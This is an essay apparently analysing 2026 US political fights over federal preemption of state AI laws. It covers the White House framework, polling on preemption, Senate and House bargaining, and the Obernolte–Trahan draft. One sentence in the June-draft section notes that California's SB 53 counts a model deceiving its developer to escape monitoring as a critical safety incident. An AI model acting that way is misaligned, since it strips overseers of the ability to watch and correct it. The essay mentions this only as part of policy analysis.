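The March framework partly addressed Wiener's complaint about inconsistency, because the White House was now asking Congress to act, at least for children. But it still asked for almost nothing on the catastrophic risks that his law covers. Lawmakers in the states with the leading AI laws criticized the framework within a day, according to Bloomberg Government.

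Republican legislators made the accountability argument more directly. Doug Fiefia of Utah, whose transparency bill died after the White House opposed it, told Politico's *Poll* (2026) that it was disappointing to see "an unelected federal bureaucrat" discourage states from dealing with their own problems. In their letter to Trump on 3 March, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, 51 state lawmakers called the matter one of federalism and offered to work with Washington on consistency. But they suspected that the administration wanted to prevent any measure "holding the tech industry accountable", and said this would keep them from doing the job their constituents had elected them to do.

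In June, about 200 legislators from some 40 states signed a second letter, against a bipartisan House draft that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. Bores signed it, as did Senator Robert Rodriguez of Colorado and 19 signers of the March letter. The signers warned that companies would use broad wording to get courts to strike down laws that Congress had not meant to touch. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, published both letters, so they were part of a campaign. Legislators also have an interest in keeping their powers. Still, the Republicans' signatures are more telling than the Democrats', because Republicans gained little by opposing their own president on this.

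Not every state official agreed. When Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's first AI act in 2024, he said he would prefer a federal framework, according to Hayden.

The obvious reply is that Congress is elected too. Chilson, who works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, wrote in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy* that members of Congress had already done an enormous amount of preparation and now had a plan for turning that work into law, if they could find the will. The Foundation for American Innovation thought the moratorium fight had produced a consensus that Congress should not preempt state laws without a national framework. It also thought the White House had begun to supply one.

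If Congress passed a preemption law and the president signed it, nobody could fairly call it undemocratic, and voters could punish the members who supported it. But the law would be hard to change later. Colorado rewrote its AI act within two years of passing it. A similar correction in Congress would normally need the House, 60 senators and the president, and when nothing passes, each party can blame the other. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

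Carson's comparison with social media is about this kind of delay. He predicted that preemption would lead to worse problems than two decades of unregulated social media had, according to Common Dreams. The legislators who signed the June letter drew the same lesson. The history of Section 230, the federal shield for online platforms, supports him. The 1996 law overrides conflicting state laws, and Congress has made only one major cut to it, in 2018, for sex trafficking. But preemption can't explain everything that went wrong with social media, because states were always free to pass privacy laws, and California passed the first comprehensive one only in 2018.

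In the framework, the White House wanted to stop state laws that "act contrary to the United States’ national strategy to achieve global AI dominance". EPIC saw this as an open-ended instruction. The executive branch writes that strategy, so if Congress copied the phrase into a statute, a president might be able to widen preemption by revising the strategy, without a vote in any legislature. Congress could avoid this by leaving the phrase out.

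Supporters of preemption also make an accountability argument. A company that sells one AI model nationwide may follow California's rules everywhere, even though people in Nebraska cannot vote in California. The Senate Commerce Committee, under Ted Cruz, argued in June 2025 that no single state should be able to set AI rules for the whole country. James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center said that what a state like California or New York does affects consumers in all fifty. He added that nearly a quarter of the 2025 bills came from New York, California, Colorado and Illinois. That figure shows little, because those four states also have nearly a quarter of the country's people.

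His broader point is stronger, since California alone passed 8 of the 26 laws on MultiState's list that bind private companies. How much this should bother a Nebraskan depends on the law. SB 53 mostly makes developers publish information, which Nebraskans can read too. A state rule that changed how a model answered everyone's questions would be harder to defend. Congress could override a rule like that by name, or set a national standard for it, and leave the other state laws alone. A general ban on state regulation of AI development would keep California from setting rules that affect Nebraskans, but it would also stop Californians from regulating AI development in their own state.

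### What the patchwork costs

A patchwork of state and local AI laws could cost too much even if it were more democratic. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Lauds Unified National Framework Governing AI* (2026), Neil Bradley praised Trump for promising clarity after "years of regulatory confusion" in states and cities, but didn't estimate what the confusion had cost. A coalition led by Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, told Congress in January that fragmented rules threatened national security. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation* (2025) predicted "uneven compliance burdens" because companies would have to monitor and follow changing laws in many states. The law firm's prediction is reasonable, but a figure in dollars or hours of work would make the argument much stronger.

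The laws on MultiState's list illustrate the burden on a small company that offers a chatbot for people with mental health problems. Utah allows the chatbot if the company tells users that they are talking to a machine and does not sell their identifiable health information. Illinois and Nevada bar the chatbot from providing therapy. If it also counts as a companion, California and New York require a protocol for users who talk about harming themselves, and California requires reminders for minors as well. Maine requires the company to disclose that the chatbot is not human if customers could be misled.

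These rules do form a patchwork, and a company without a lawyer could easily get them wrong. But most of them can be met together. A company that discloses everywhere that its chatbot is an AI and writes one good self-harm protocol has done most of what California, New York, Utah and Maine require. In Illinois and Nevada, it would have to change the product or stay out. Hayden sees the overlap among state laws as a sign that they are converging on shared concerns, and thinks Congress could use them as a template.

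Companies also pay to track bills that never pass, because they cannot know in January which 26 of 1,136 bills will bind them by November. MultiState has hundreds of clients who want legislation tracked. This cost falls hardest on small firms, and it remains even though few bills end up binding companies by Adler's and MultiState's counts.

The patchwork argument holds for small companies with products that several states regulate differently. But it supports a national standard better than it supports a ban on state laws without one. The Americans for Prosperity coalition asked only for temporary preemption while Congress worked on a lasting framework (*Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations*, 2026). A time limit, which the March framework lacked, would reduce the loss of accountability.

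### Polls on preemption

Both sides say the public agrees with them. Jones's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, claimed that "poll after poll" had shown that only Big Tech thought preemption was a good idea. TechNet, a technology trade group, claimed in its *National Tracking Poll* (2025) that the "vast majority of Americans" wanted a single national policy.

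Polls on preemption asked different questions. TechNet made people choose between one national policy and fifty state policies. The Institute for Family Studies, which opposes preemption, asked in its *Poll* about blocking states from regulating AI. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) who should lead on AI regulation.

| Sponsor | Date and sample | Wording | Answers |
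|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet, with Morning Consult | 22–24 November 2025; 1,978 registered voters | Choice between "a single national development policy around artificial intelligence" and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies around artificial intelligence"; respondents had to pick the one they preferred, even if neither was quite right | National 71%, states 29% |
| Institute for Family Studies, with YouGov | November 2025; American voters | Support or oppose adding to "a military spending bill" a provision that "would block states from regulating artificial intelligence" | Oppose 57%, support 19%, unsure 24% |
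| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March 2026; 1,330 adults | Whether the federal government or state governments "should take the lead on regulating artificial intelligence" | Federal 52%, states 15%, not sure 33% |

A voter could consistently give the majority answer in both the TechNet and Institute for Family Studies polls, which date from the same month and seem to contradict each other. Someone may want a national policy and also want states to be free to add to it. TechNet did not offer that option or a "don't know", and its phrase "50 individual states mandating" sounds burdensome at first hearing. After the pollsters read out a series of statements, most of them in favor of national rules, support for a single policy rose only from 71 to 75 percent, so the framing of the choice probably mattered more than the arguments.

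The institute's wording pushes respondents the other way, because "block" sounds negative. Some people may also have objected to putting AI policy in a military bill, whatever the policy was. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), which reports another of the institute's surveys, found that 62 percent of voters agreed that states should be "free" to regulate the use of AI in businesses and at home, but that word sounds positive and so encourages agreement. In June, the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, reported that majorities in two congressional districts opposed efforts to "weaken" state AI laws (*Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws*, 2026).

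TechNet also tested the argument about large states by wording a question two ways. It asked about half of its sample whether "individual states" should be unable to control AI development for the rest of the country, and 64 percent agreed. When it asked the others about "large states like California or Texas", 60 percent agreed. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, but naming the two states did not increase agreement.

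Annenberg's question is the most neutral of the three, and its result counts against Jones's claim. More than three times as many people wanted the federal government to lead as wanted the states to, and Democrats preferred federal leadership by 57 percent to 15. But federal leadership does not have to exclude the states, and a third of the sample had no view. When Annenberg asked in June and July whether the government had done too much or too little to regulate AI, 68 percent said too little and 8 percent said too much.

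## Kratsios and Sacks seek Democratic votes

An ordinary bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans could not turn the March framework into law without Democrats. On 19 March, the evening before the release, Kratsios told Fox News that the White House wanted a law that year, "as fast as we can", and believed the plan could get bipartisan support. But the congressional leaders he mentioned meeting were all Republicans, from the House and Senate majorities.

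Kratsios was more cautious on 24 March at the Hill and Valley Forum, a Washington conference for technology executives and politicians. He called a bipartisan bill that could pass both chambers a "big challenge", but said he was still "very optimistic" about getting something done that year (Mueller, 2026, *White House doubles down on AI bill*). Speaker Mike Johnson told the same audience that "inaction is unacceptable" but gave no date for a vote.

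The next day, at an Axios summit, Kratsios said "we can't have preemption without other stuff attached to it" and that there had to be "a give and take", according to Nextgov's *White House official advocates for a ‘give and take’*. This was a change from 2025, when he and Sacks backed a moratorium that came with no federal standard.

Sacks made the boldest prediction, telling Bloomberg Television on 26 March that Congress could pass a bipartisan bill within months and that there were "a lot of Democrats who would like to see a single, national framework", according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026). He also said he was leaving his post as White House AI and crypto adviser. He had been a special government employee, a status limited to 130 days of work in any 12 months, Bose reported for Reuters. He promised to keep promoting the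 framework in his new role as co-chair, with Kratsios, of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

Sacks's departure probably made little difference to the negotiations. The newsletter *AI & Tech Brief* (2026) predicted that he would remain influential and named Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, as the administration's lead staff member on AI policy. But *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the council Sacks joined also included Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg's membership is unlikely to have reassured Democrats who already thought the framework was written for Big Tech.

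### What the White House offered and what Democrats found missing

Sacks summarized the framework's subjects as "four C's": children, communities, creators and censorship. The first three were the most likely to attract Democrats. He and Kratsios named child safety as the best prospect for early agreement, according to DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). Axios reported that the White House wanted to pair preemption with bipartisan children's online safety bills.

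Child safety was a sensible place to start, but the House and Senate disagreed about it. The House Energy and Commerce Committee had just advanced a version of the Kids Online Safety Act without its duty of care, and senators found it too weak. The White House's offer also left out the duty of care, the protection that many of the bill's supporters cared about most.

The White House asked Congress to write its Ratepayer Protection Pledge into law, which would require technology companies to "build, bring or buy" the power for their data centers. Even Gottheimer gave the framework some credit on energy costs. But when an Axios interviewer asked Kratsios about voters' fears over jobs, child safety and changes to daily life, he kept returning to the pledge, according to Axios' *Kratsios says Trump AI push won't raise power bills*. The pledge includes promises to hire and train people who live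 near data centers, but it would not help workers elsewhere whose jobs had been automated.

Kratsios also told the summit that the administration wanted to stop companies from using writers' and musicians' work as AI output for commercial purposes. The framework left the dispute over training data to the courts, so it offered creators less than his remark suggests. Some attendees complained that the copyright section was unclear, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift*.

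As another part of the "give," Kratsios said states could do "anything they would like" when buying AI for their own use. But states already had this power, and the December order had told him not to propose taking it away, so Democrats would gain nothing new from it.

The newsletter *Tech* (2026) lists what Democrats thought the White House had left out: labor, education, privacy, transparency, content authenticity, a serious role for states and ways for consumers to seek redress. They also wanted any deal to cover civil rights, energy and data centers. The list is partly unfair, since the framework has recommendations on job training, education and electricity bills. But the Democrats were right that it leaves out civil rights, adults' privacy and the transparency of AI developers.

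Disclosure requirements for frontier developers would have fit within the framework. Liability was harder to add because Democrats wanted people harmed by AI to be able to hold companies responsible, while the White House wanted to avoid "open-ended liability" and to stop states from penalizing developers for other people's crimes.

### Cantwell and the other possible votes

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had led her party's negotiations on preemption in 2025. In a statement to *AI & Tech Brief*, she said the framework "identifies key areas to address" and that she was "committed to developing a federal standard that works". She wanted the standard to sustain innovation and assure people that AI was safe, reliable, respectful of their work and not a threat to national security.

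The newsletter called this the first credible sign that bipartisan negotiations were possible, but Cantwell endorsed none of the framework's provisions. She had not committed to preemption either, because a federal standard can set a minimum that states may exceed. She had met Kratsios several weeks before the framework came out. In late March she said talks with the White House were still "at that conceptual level", according to Politico's *Trump’s partisan AI pitch stalls on the Hill* (2026).

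Mark Warner of Virginia went a little further and was open to a national law that overrode state rules if it had substantive safeguards, but he told Politico he doubted the parties could reach a deal soon. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, had not publicly attacked the framework. Tony Samp, an AI adviser at the lobbying and law firm DLA Piper, thought Schumer and Cantwell were "keeping their powder dry" until they saw a bill.

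Sacks was right that many Democrats wanted a national law, including Gottheimer, Lieu and Sam Liccardo, who represents part of Silicon Valley. But they wanted it to include protections that the framework lacked, and most of the Democrats known to be interested sat in the House, where Republicans could pass a bill without them. In the Senate, where Republicans needed at least seven Democrats, only Cantwell and Warner had publicly shown interest. Six other Democratic senators were sponsoring the GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal the order that had produced the framework.

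Those six might still have supported a statute in exchange for concessions, even though they opposed Trump's order. One of them, Chris Coons of Delaware, also sponsored a bill protecting people's voices and likenesses from unauthorized digital copies, a subject on which the White House wanted Congress to consider acting.

### Lieu's case for waiting

Ted Lieu wrote on X in April that "a number of provisions" in the framework "are good", but he could not support preempting the states "without federal standards". He also thought Democrats should wait, because they had a good chance of winning the House in November and a majority would give them more leverage over any deal. In *The Democrat who thinks she can land an AI deal with Republicans* (2026), published in late May, he said the House Democratic commission was preparing a plan for "after we flip the House".

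Delay hurt Democrats less than it hurt Republicans. As long as Congress did nothing, California's safety law stayed in force and other states could pass their own. Lieu told reporters in early June that until Congress acted, "you're going to have to have states do this in the meantime", according to Semafor. Each new state law made the delay worse for companies that wanted a single national rule.

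There was also a good case against waiting. *Tech* pointed out that Republicans might offer concessions in 2026 that they would not consider once they were in the minority. Democrats could already block bills in the Senate. Winning the House would let them decide which bills came to a vote there, but to pass a law they would still need Republican votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Waiting also left people in the many states without broad AI laws with little new protection.

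Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, a House Democrat who was negotiating with a Republican, also objected to waiting. She asked how, if there were a catastrophe or mass layoffs, she could tell constituents that "we were just waiting until we had the gavels". Some progressives distrusted the wait because they feared the party would eventually push for preemption itself, Politico reported. Sean Vitka of the advocacy group Demand Progress, who shared that fear, told Politico that the Democratic commission seemed designed to signal that some "corporate-aligned Democrats" were "open for business".

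Lieu was still willing to legislate with Republicans in 2026. On 27 April he and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the American Leadership in AI Act. *REPS LIEU AND OBERNOLTE INTRODUCE BIPARTISAN BILL TO ADVANCE AMERICAN LEADERSHIP* (2026), from Lieu's office, says the bill combines more than 20 bipartisan proposals on subjects such as AI standards, research and support for workers. A month later the bill had not advanced. Congress's inaction on even these proposals gave Lieu some reason to doubt that it would settle preemption before the election.

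### Progressive opposition to data centers

At the Hill and Valley Forum, Sacks acknowledged that progressive pushback to data centers "has really been a struggle". Hundreds of advocacy groups, led by Food and Water Watch, had asked Congress in 2025 for a national moratorium on new data centers, according to Portuondo (2026), in *Data center moratorium gains traction among Hill progressives*. Senator Bernie Sanders took up the idea in December, and by early March a handful of House members had joined him. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Sacks attacked Sanders's call and warned of a "fit of pessimism" about AI (Fortune, 2026).

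The day after Sacks spoke at the forum, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York released the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. It would immediately stop the construction and upgrading of large AI data centers above certain electricity loads. Mollenkamp, in *Data center moratorium pitched as counter to AI impacts*, explains that the ban could end only after Congress had passed three kinds of law:

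- The government would have to review AI products before release, to check that they did not threaten people's health, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers would have to share in the economic gains from AI, with policies to prevent job losses.
- New data centers could not raise electricity prices or harm the environment, would have to create union jobs, and could be built only where communities had the power to reject them.

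The bill would also ban exports of AI chips and other computing hardware to countries without similar rules. Its sponsors called it a "reasonable pause" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. The pause could easily last for years, given how much Congress would have to pass before it ended.

The bill was a poor fit for the bargain Kratsios wanted, which combined protection from higher electricity bills with faster permits for data centers. A member who wanted construction to stop could hardly vote for the permits. Ocasio-Cortez also dismissed the ratepayer pledge, saying "people aren't feeling it. It's not working." Her verdict was premature, because companies had signed the pledge only about three weeks earlier, but it was a fair reminder that voters would judge the pledge by their electricity bills.

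Few members of Congress supported the moratorium. Warner called it "idiocy". When Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June, it had nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), far too few to stop a deal that other Democrats wanted. The public mood behind the moratorium was probably a bigger problem for Sacks. Sanders's office counted more than 100 communities that had enacted moratoriums, and in an NBC News poll from February and March, 57 percent of voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. But neither party had an advantage on the issue. Twenty percent trusted Republicans to handle AI well, 19 percent trusted Democrats and 33 percent trusted neither.

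### Republican dissent

The White House would have needed at least seven Democrats even if all 53 Republican senators had voted yes. Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn had both voted against the moratorium in 2025. If both had also opposed a bill based on the framework, the White House would have needed nine Democrats.

Blackburn published her own 291-page draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, on 18 March, two days before the framework. She said that Trump had asked her to "take a shot at drafting this" as a starting point. A White House spokesperson did not directly address the proposal, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). Nextgov wrote that the draft closely mirrored the framework, but the two differ on most of the disputed points. The comparison below draws on *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial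 Intelligence* (Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, 2026) and *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026).

| Subject | White House framework | Blackburn's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to users, especially children | Safety features and age checks; no "open-ended liability" | Duty of care for AI developers and online platforms |
| Lawsuits | States could not penalize developers for a third party's unlawful conduct | Attorneys general and private parties could sue developers over defective AI systems |
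| Training on copyrighted work | Leave it to the courts | Not fair use without permission |
| Jobs | Training and research | Quarterly reports on layoffs linked to AI |
| Most capable models | Agencies should be able to understand them | Federal program to evaluate them for dangers such as loss of control |

Blackburn's preemption was also narrower. Federal child safety rules would override a state's only where the two directly conflicted, according to the law firm Steptoe, and states could protect minors more strictly. *This Senator Penned First Draft of Trump's Federal AI Guidebook* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Blackburn as wanting a floor for child safety and the White House as wanting a ceiling, though the framework's wording is too unclear to confirm that it sets a ceiling.

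Much of the draft came from Democrats. Blackburn included Coons's bill on digital replicas, a bill by Dick Durbin of Illinois that would let people sue over harmful AI systems, and one by Cantwell on identifying AI-generated content. Peter Welch of Vermont had written the part that would help copyright holders find out whether a company had trained a model on their work. The draft therefore addressed several Democratic complaints, including those about redress, content authenticity and jobs. It also included provisions that most Democrats would probably dislike, such as mandatory audits for political bias, which Blackburn presented as protection for conservatives. The draft would end Section 230, the liability shield for online platforms, after two years.

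In April Blackburn told Mitchell that she would accept changes but insisted on two bills: the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act, with its duty of care, and the GUARD Act, Hawley's bill to ban AI companion chatbots for minors. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies expected House leaders to try to strip the draft of its substance in exchange for broad preemption. Nathan Leamer, whose group favors preemption, dismissed the draft as the "name, image, and likeness" version of the framework. Blackburn had a House ally in Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who worked on children's online safety. Houchin also wanted "a floor rather than a ceiling" because she thought states could respond to parents faster than Congress.

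Hawley was friendlier to the White House. At the Axios summit he said that a plan with a federal standard was "a very different thing" from just saying no to state laws, and that it had "the makings" of a framework that could work. But he said state child safety laws should stay in place "no matter what", and he praised the White House for exempting them. He would have good reason to change his mind if Congress exempted only general laws and overrode state rules on chatbots, which the framework's wording seems to allow.

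Republican state officials were divided too. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, told NPR (*Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, 2026) that she liked the idea of strong federal legislation but wanted states to keep their powers until it existed, a position close to Don Beyer's. Tracy Pennycuick, a Pennsylvania senator with her own chatbot bill, was only "mildly interested" in Washington's efforts because, she said, "It just takes too long." Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, had found the ten-year moratorium "genuinely scary" but saw the framework as a step in the right direction. Trump's closeness to the AI industry still worried him.

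These officials could not vote in Congress, but Republican senators had listened to them in 2025. *White House releases AI policy blueprint for Congress* reports that John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, said many of his members worried about "trampling state's rights" and that he was "trying to figure out how to thread that needle".

The dissent also showed that a duty of care and a right to sue might attract a majority, since both would have appealed to Blackburn, Hawley and many Democrats. To offer them, the White House would have had to give up much of what it wanted on liability, and House Republican leaders might then have objected. A bill closer to the framework risked losing both Blackburn and most Democrats. The White House still lacked Blackburn's support that spring, according to Axios, and began negotiating with her over a combined package in June.

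### The talks of April and May

In April Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told Politico, "We're working right now amongst Republicans", but said Democrats were "well aware of what's going on". Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said that nobody had presented him with any proposals and that he had not spoken to the White House about the framework. An unnamed White House official said conversations with legislators were productive. Some contacts may have been private, but the only known conversation with a leading Democrat, between Kratsios and Cantwell, took place before the framework was released.

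Gottheimer blamed House Republican leaders for ending the bipartisan AI task force and handing "the keys largely to the White House". Obernolte, one of the Republicans most eager for a national law, also would have liked a joint panel. He called the framework "very helpful" but told reporters that "this needs to be bipartisan", and warned that Congress was running out of time. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026), members returned in mid-April to a packed agenda that included the Iran war and funding the government.

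Republicans could have avoided the 60-vote rule by putting parts of the plan into another budget bill. A Democratic aide told Politico that getting them included would be a "knife fight". Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was working on a bill with Thune and the White House and hoped to have something by the end of April. Politico and Semafor did not mention a proposal from him in their later accounts of the competing proposals.

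The most serious bipartisan talks were between House members. Obernolte first negotiated with Liccardo, who withdrew his support from the expected bill that spring. Liccardo described Obernolte as "open-minded" but constrained by other Republicans. Obernolte then turned to Trahan, who did not have the explicit approval of her party's leaders. Jeffries said he had not talked to her about it.

By mid-May Obernolte and Trahan were discussing a much narrower preemption than the White House had proposed, according to *House talks look at blocking some state AI laws* (2026). It would override state laws on frontier developers, such as those of California and New York, and might expire after two years. State laws that did not regulate developers would probably survive. The two still disagreed about whether federal vetting of advanced models should be compulsory, as Trahan wanted. Even this version,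 which one safety advocate called "a litigation magnet", worried some advocates because they thought companies would claim in court that state rules on privacy or children's safety forced them to change how they developed their models.

Politico's reports on these talks do not mention any role for Kratsios or Sacks. By then, Anthropic's Mythos, a model reportedly able to find security flaws that human hackers could not, had officials debating whether the government should vet advanced AI. Some wanted companies to get White House approval before releasing a model, which would have been far stricter than anything in the framework.

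In early June, a day after Trump signed an order on advanced AI, Semafor asked Cantwell whether Congress could still pass a law that year. She replied, "It's June," and added that before the order, "we were willing to talk."

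## The bipartisan House draft of June 2026 and the split among Democrats

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which they had negotiated together. Two other Democrats, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, backed the release, as did the Republicans Erin Houchin and Scott Franklin, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan accepted a three-year ban on state laws that regulate AI development in return for several protections that Democrats had found missing from the March framework. The leaders of the House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft the same day.

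### Audits and enforcement

The draft's safety rules are based on California's SB 53. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework. The deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents would match California's, and the reports would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department.

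The draft would require outside audits, which the California and New York laws do not. CAISI would license private "independent verification organizations", and each large developer would have to hire one within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The auditor would see unredacted company material and check whether the developer was following its framework and whether the framework was good enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. SB 53 leaves that second judgment to the company. An Illinois bill, then awaiting the governor's signature, also required outside audits but had no system for licensing the auditors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

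Developers would choose their own auditors, which would give an auditor some reason to please its client. The draft would also make auditors immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. Immunity might persuade more firms to do audits, but a firm that missed a danger would face little penalty beyond losing its license.

Both the federal attorney general and state attorneys general could sue violators, and fines could reach $1 million a day. A ten-day violation could therefore cost $10 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the federal penalties may still be weaker in some cases, because the state laws do not clearly limit what a company can owe for a single day.

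State attorneys general could also choose to receive the incident and audit reports. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), Trahan's office said this kept the federal government from being "a single point of failure". That would matter to Democrats who doubted that Trump's Justice Department would sue AI companies. The office compared the arrangement to the Clean Air Act, but that act gives states more power. It generally lets them set stricter limits on factories and power plants, whereas the draft would let them enforce the federal standard but not raise it.

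### Three years without state laws on development

The preemption clause would stop states from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate how companies deploy, distribute and use AI. General laws on civil rights, labor, privacy and copyright would survive, as would common-law claims such as product liability.

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois bill, and would "preempt" two other California laws, one only in part. Roll Call noted that the draft doesn't distinguish between federalizing and preempting. States could enforce the new federal rules but not their own, so "federalize" is a milder term for preempting a state law and replacing it with a similar federal one.

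The federal replacement is close to the state laws but weaker in places. A 15-day federal deadline for reporting incidents would replace New York's 72-hour one. Large developers would no longer have to file statements of ownership with New York. California and Illinois require frontier developers to tell employees about their whistleblower rights and give them an anonymous way to raise concerns, while the draft only bans retaliation. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident also leaves out a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, which SB 53 includes.

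One of the other two California laws, AB 2013, requires developers of every size to post summaries of their training data. Trahan's office defended dropping it, saying it burdens startups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies. SB 942 requires companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video. The draft would replace this requirement with voluntary standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Josh Gottheimer had said in March that voluntary standards "won't do the trick".

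States would also lose the power to require tests before a company releases a model, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. How much else they would lose depends on what counts as development. The Future of Privacy Forum expects laws on how companies offer chatbots to survive fairly easily, but is less sure about laws that require changes in how a company trains or designs the model. California's chatbot law could fall on either side because it requires both reminders to take a break, which are part of the product, and measures to stop chatbots from producing sexual images for minors, which may require a company to retrain its model.

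The three-year limit applies only to the preemption. The federal duties would continue, so from the fourth year they would be a minimum that states could exceed. Trahan's office said the deadline would force Congress "to remain engaged". But Congress could extend the preemption, as it did with an earlier limit on states. In 1998 it set a three-year moratorium on state taxes on internet access, then extended it several times and made it permanent in 2016.

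### What Trahan obtained and gave up

| Subject | March framework | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| State laws on AI development | States could not regulate it; no time limit | States could not specifically regulate it for three years |
| State laws on AI use | No undue burdens on activity that would be lawful without AI | States could regulate use and deployment |
| Lawsuits | States could not penalize developers for a third party's unlawful conduct | Common-law claims survive, including product liability |
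| Frontier developers | No safety duties; agencies should be able to understand the most capable models | Public frameworks, incident reports, outside audits and a ban on retaliation against whistleblowers |
| Regulators | Existing agencies and industry-led standards; no new rulemaking body | CAISI licenses auditors; the Commerce Secretary can write rules |
| Jobs | Training and research | Training and research, plus notice when AI is a substantial factor in a mass layoff |
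| Children | Age checks and safety features | No new duties |
| Household electricity bills | Protection from data center costs | No protection |
| Free speech | Stop officials from pressing AI providers over content | A study of such pressure, with recommendations |

Trahan's largest gains were on AI use and liability. Most of Colorado's law on automated decisions would survive, for instance, and a family could still sue a chatbot company over a child's death. The draft omits the White House's clause on third parties. She also won binding duties for frontier developers, including audits that California's legislators had dropped from SB 53.

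Obernolte could argue that the draft respected the White House's objection to a new rulemaking body, because CAISI already exists and the Commerce Secretary would write the rules. But in practice CAISI would become much more like a regulator. Congress would authorize $100 million a year for it, compared with its current $15 million.

In May, Trahan wanted compulsory federal vetting of advanced models. The draft makes government testing voluntary and assigns the compulsory checks to private auditors. It also includes less than the March framework on children's safety and electricity costs, where Democrats and the White House were fairly close. Democrats would have needed separate legislation to address those issues.

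### The case for compromise

In a joint op-ed, Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Trahan and Obernolte called many of the state efforts "serious work" but wrote that protections "that depend on your zip code are not enough", because companies build the most advanced systems in one state and sell them in all fifty. This argument supports the audits better than the disclosure rules. People in every state can already read what a developer publishes to satisfy California, but no state law in force in June gave anyone a licensed auditor's judgment of whether the developer's published framework was good enough.

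They also argued that AI legislation has to survive changes of Congress and administration, and that it would last only "if it's written by both parties". They were replying to Democrats who wanted to wait for a House majority, including Ted Lieu, who had wanted this since the spring.

Her Democratic allies were more tentative. Subramanyam called for getting "a bipartisan conversation started", and Peters said the draft would not address every problem but was "an encouraging first step", according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026). Neither mentioned preemption in his statement. Houchin did, praising the draft for "preserving the ability of states and parents to protect children", which had been her main condition.

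### The commission's refusal

Lieu, Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee, co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, wrote in the *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". They did not support it "as it currently stands", and said many of the groups they had consulted agreed with them that it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

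The co-chairs did not name a clause they opposed or a change that would win their support, so Trahan had no way to know what would have satisfied the commission. The law firm Hooper Lundy reported that House Democrats' main concern was the preemption of state laws. But Gottheimer had said in March that preemption could make sense if federal law "effectively replaces what states have built". The draft nearly does that on frontier safety, and it goes further than state law on audits. Gottheimer may have wanted more on deepfakes and workers, or thought the party could get a better deal later.

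The refusal weakens the suspicion that the commission's leaders are too close to the industry. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, made that complaint in January in its *Letter to Jeffries on AI Commission* (2026), noting that Gottheimer had worked for Microsoft and that Lieu had cautioned against regulating AI quickly. Leaders eager to give the industry preemption would have had a good opportunity in June, although some companies disliked the draft too.

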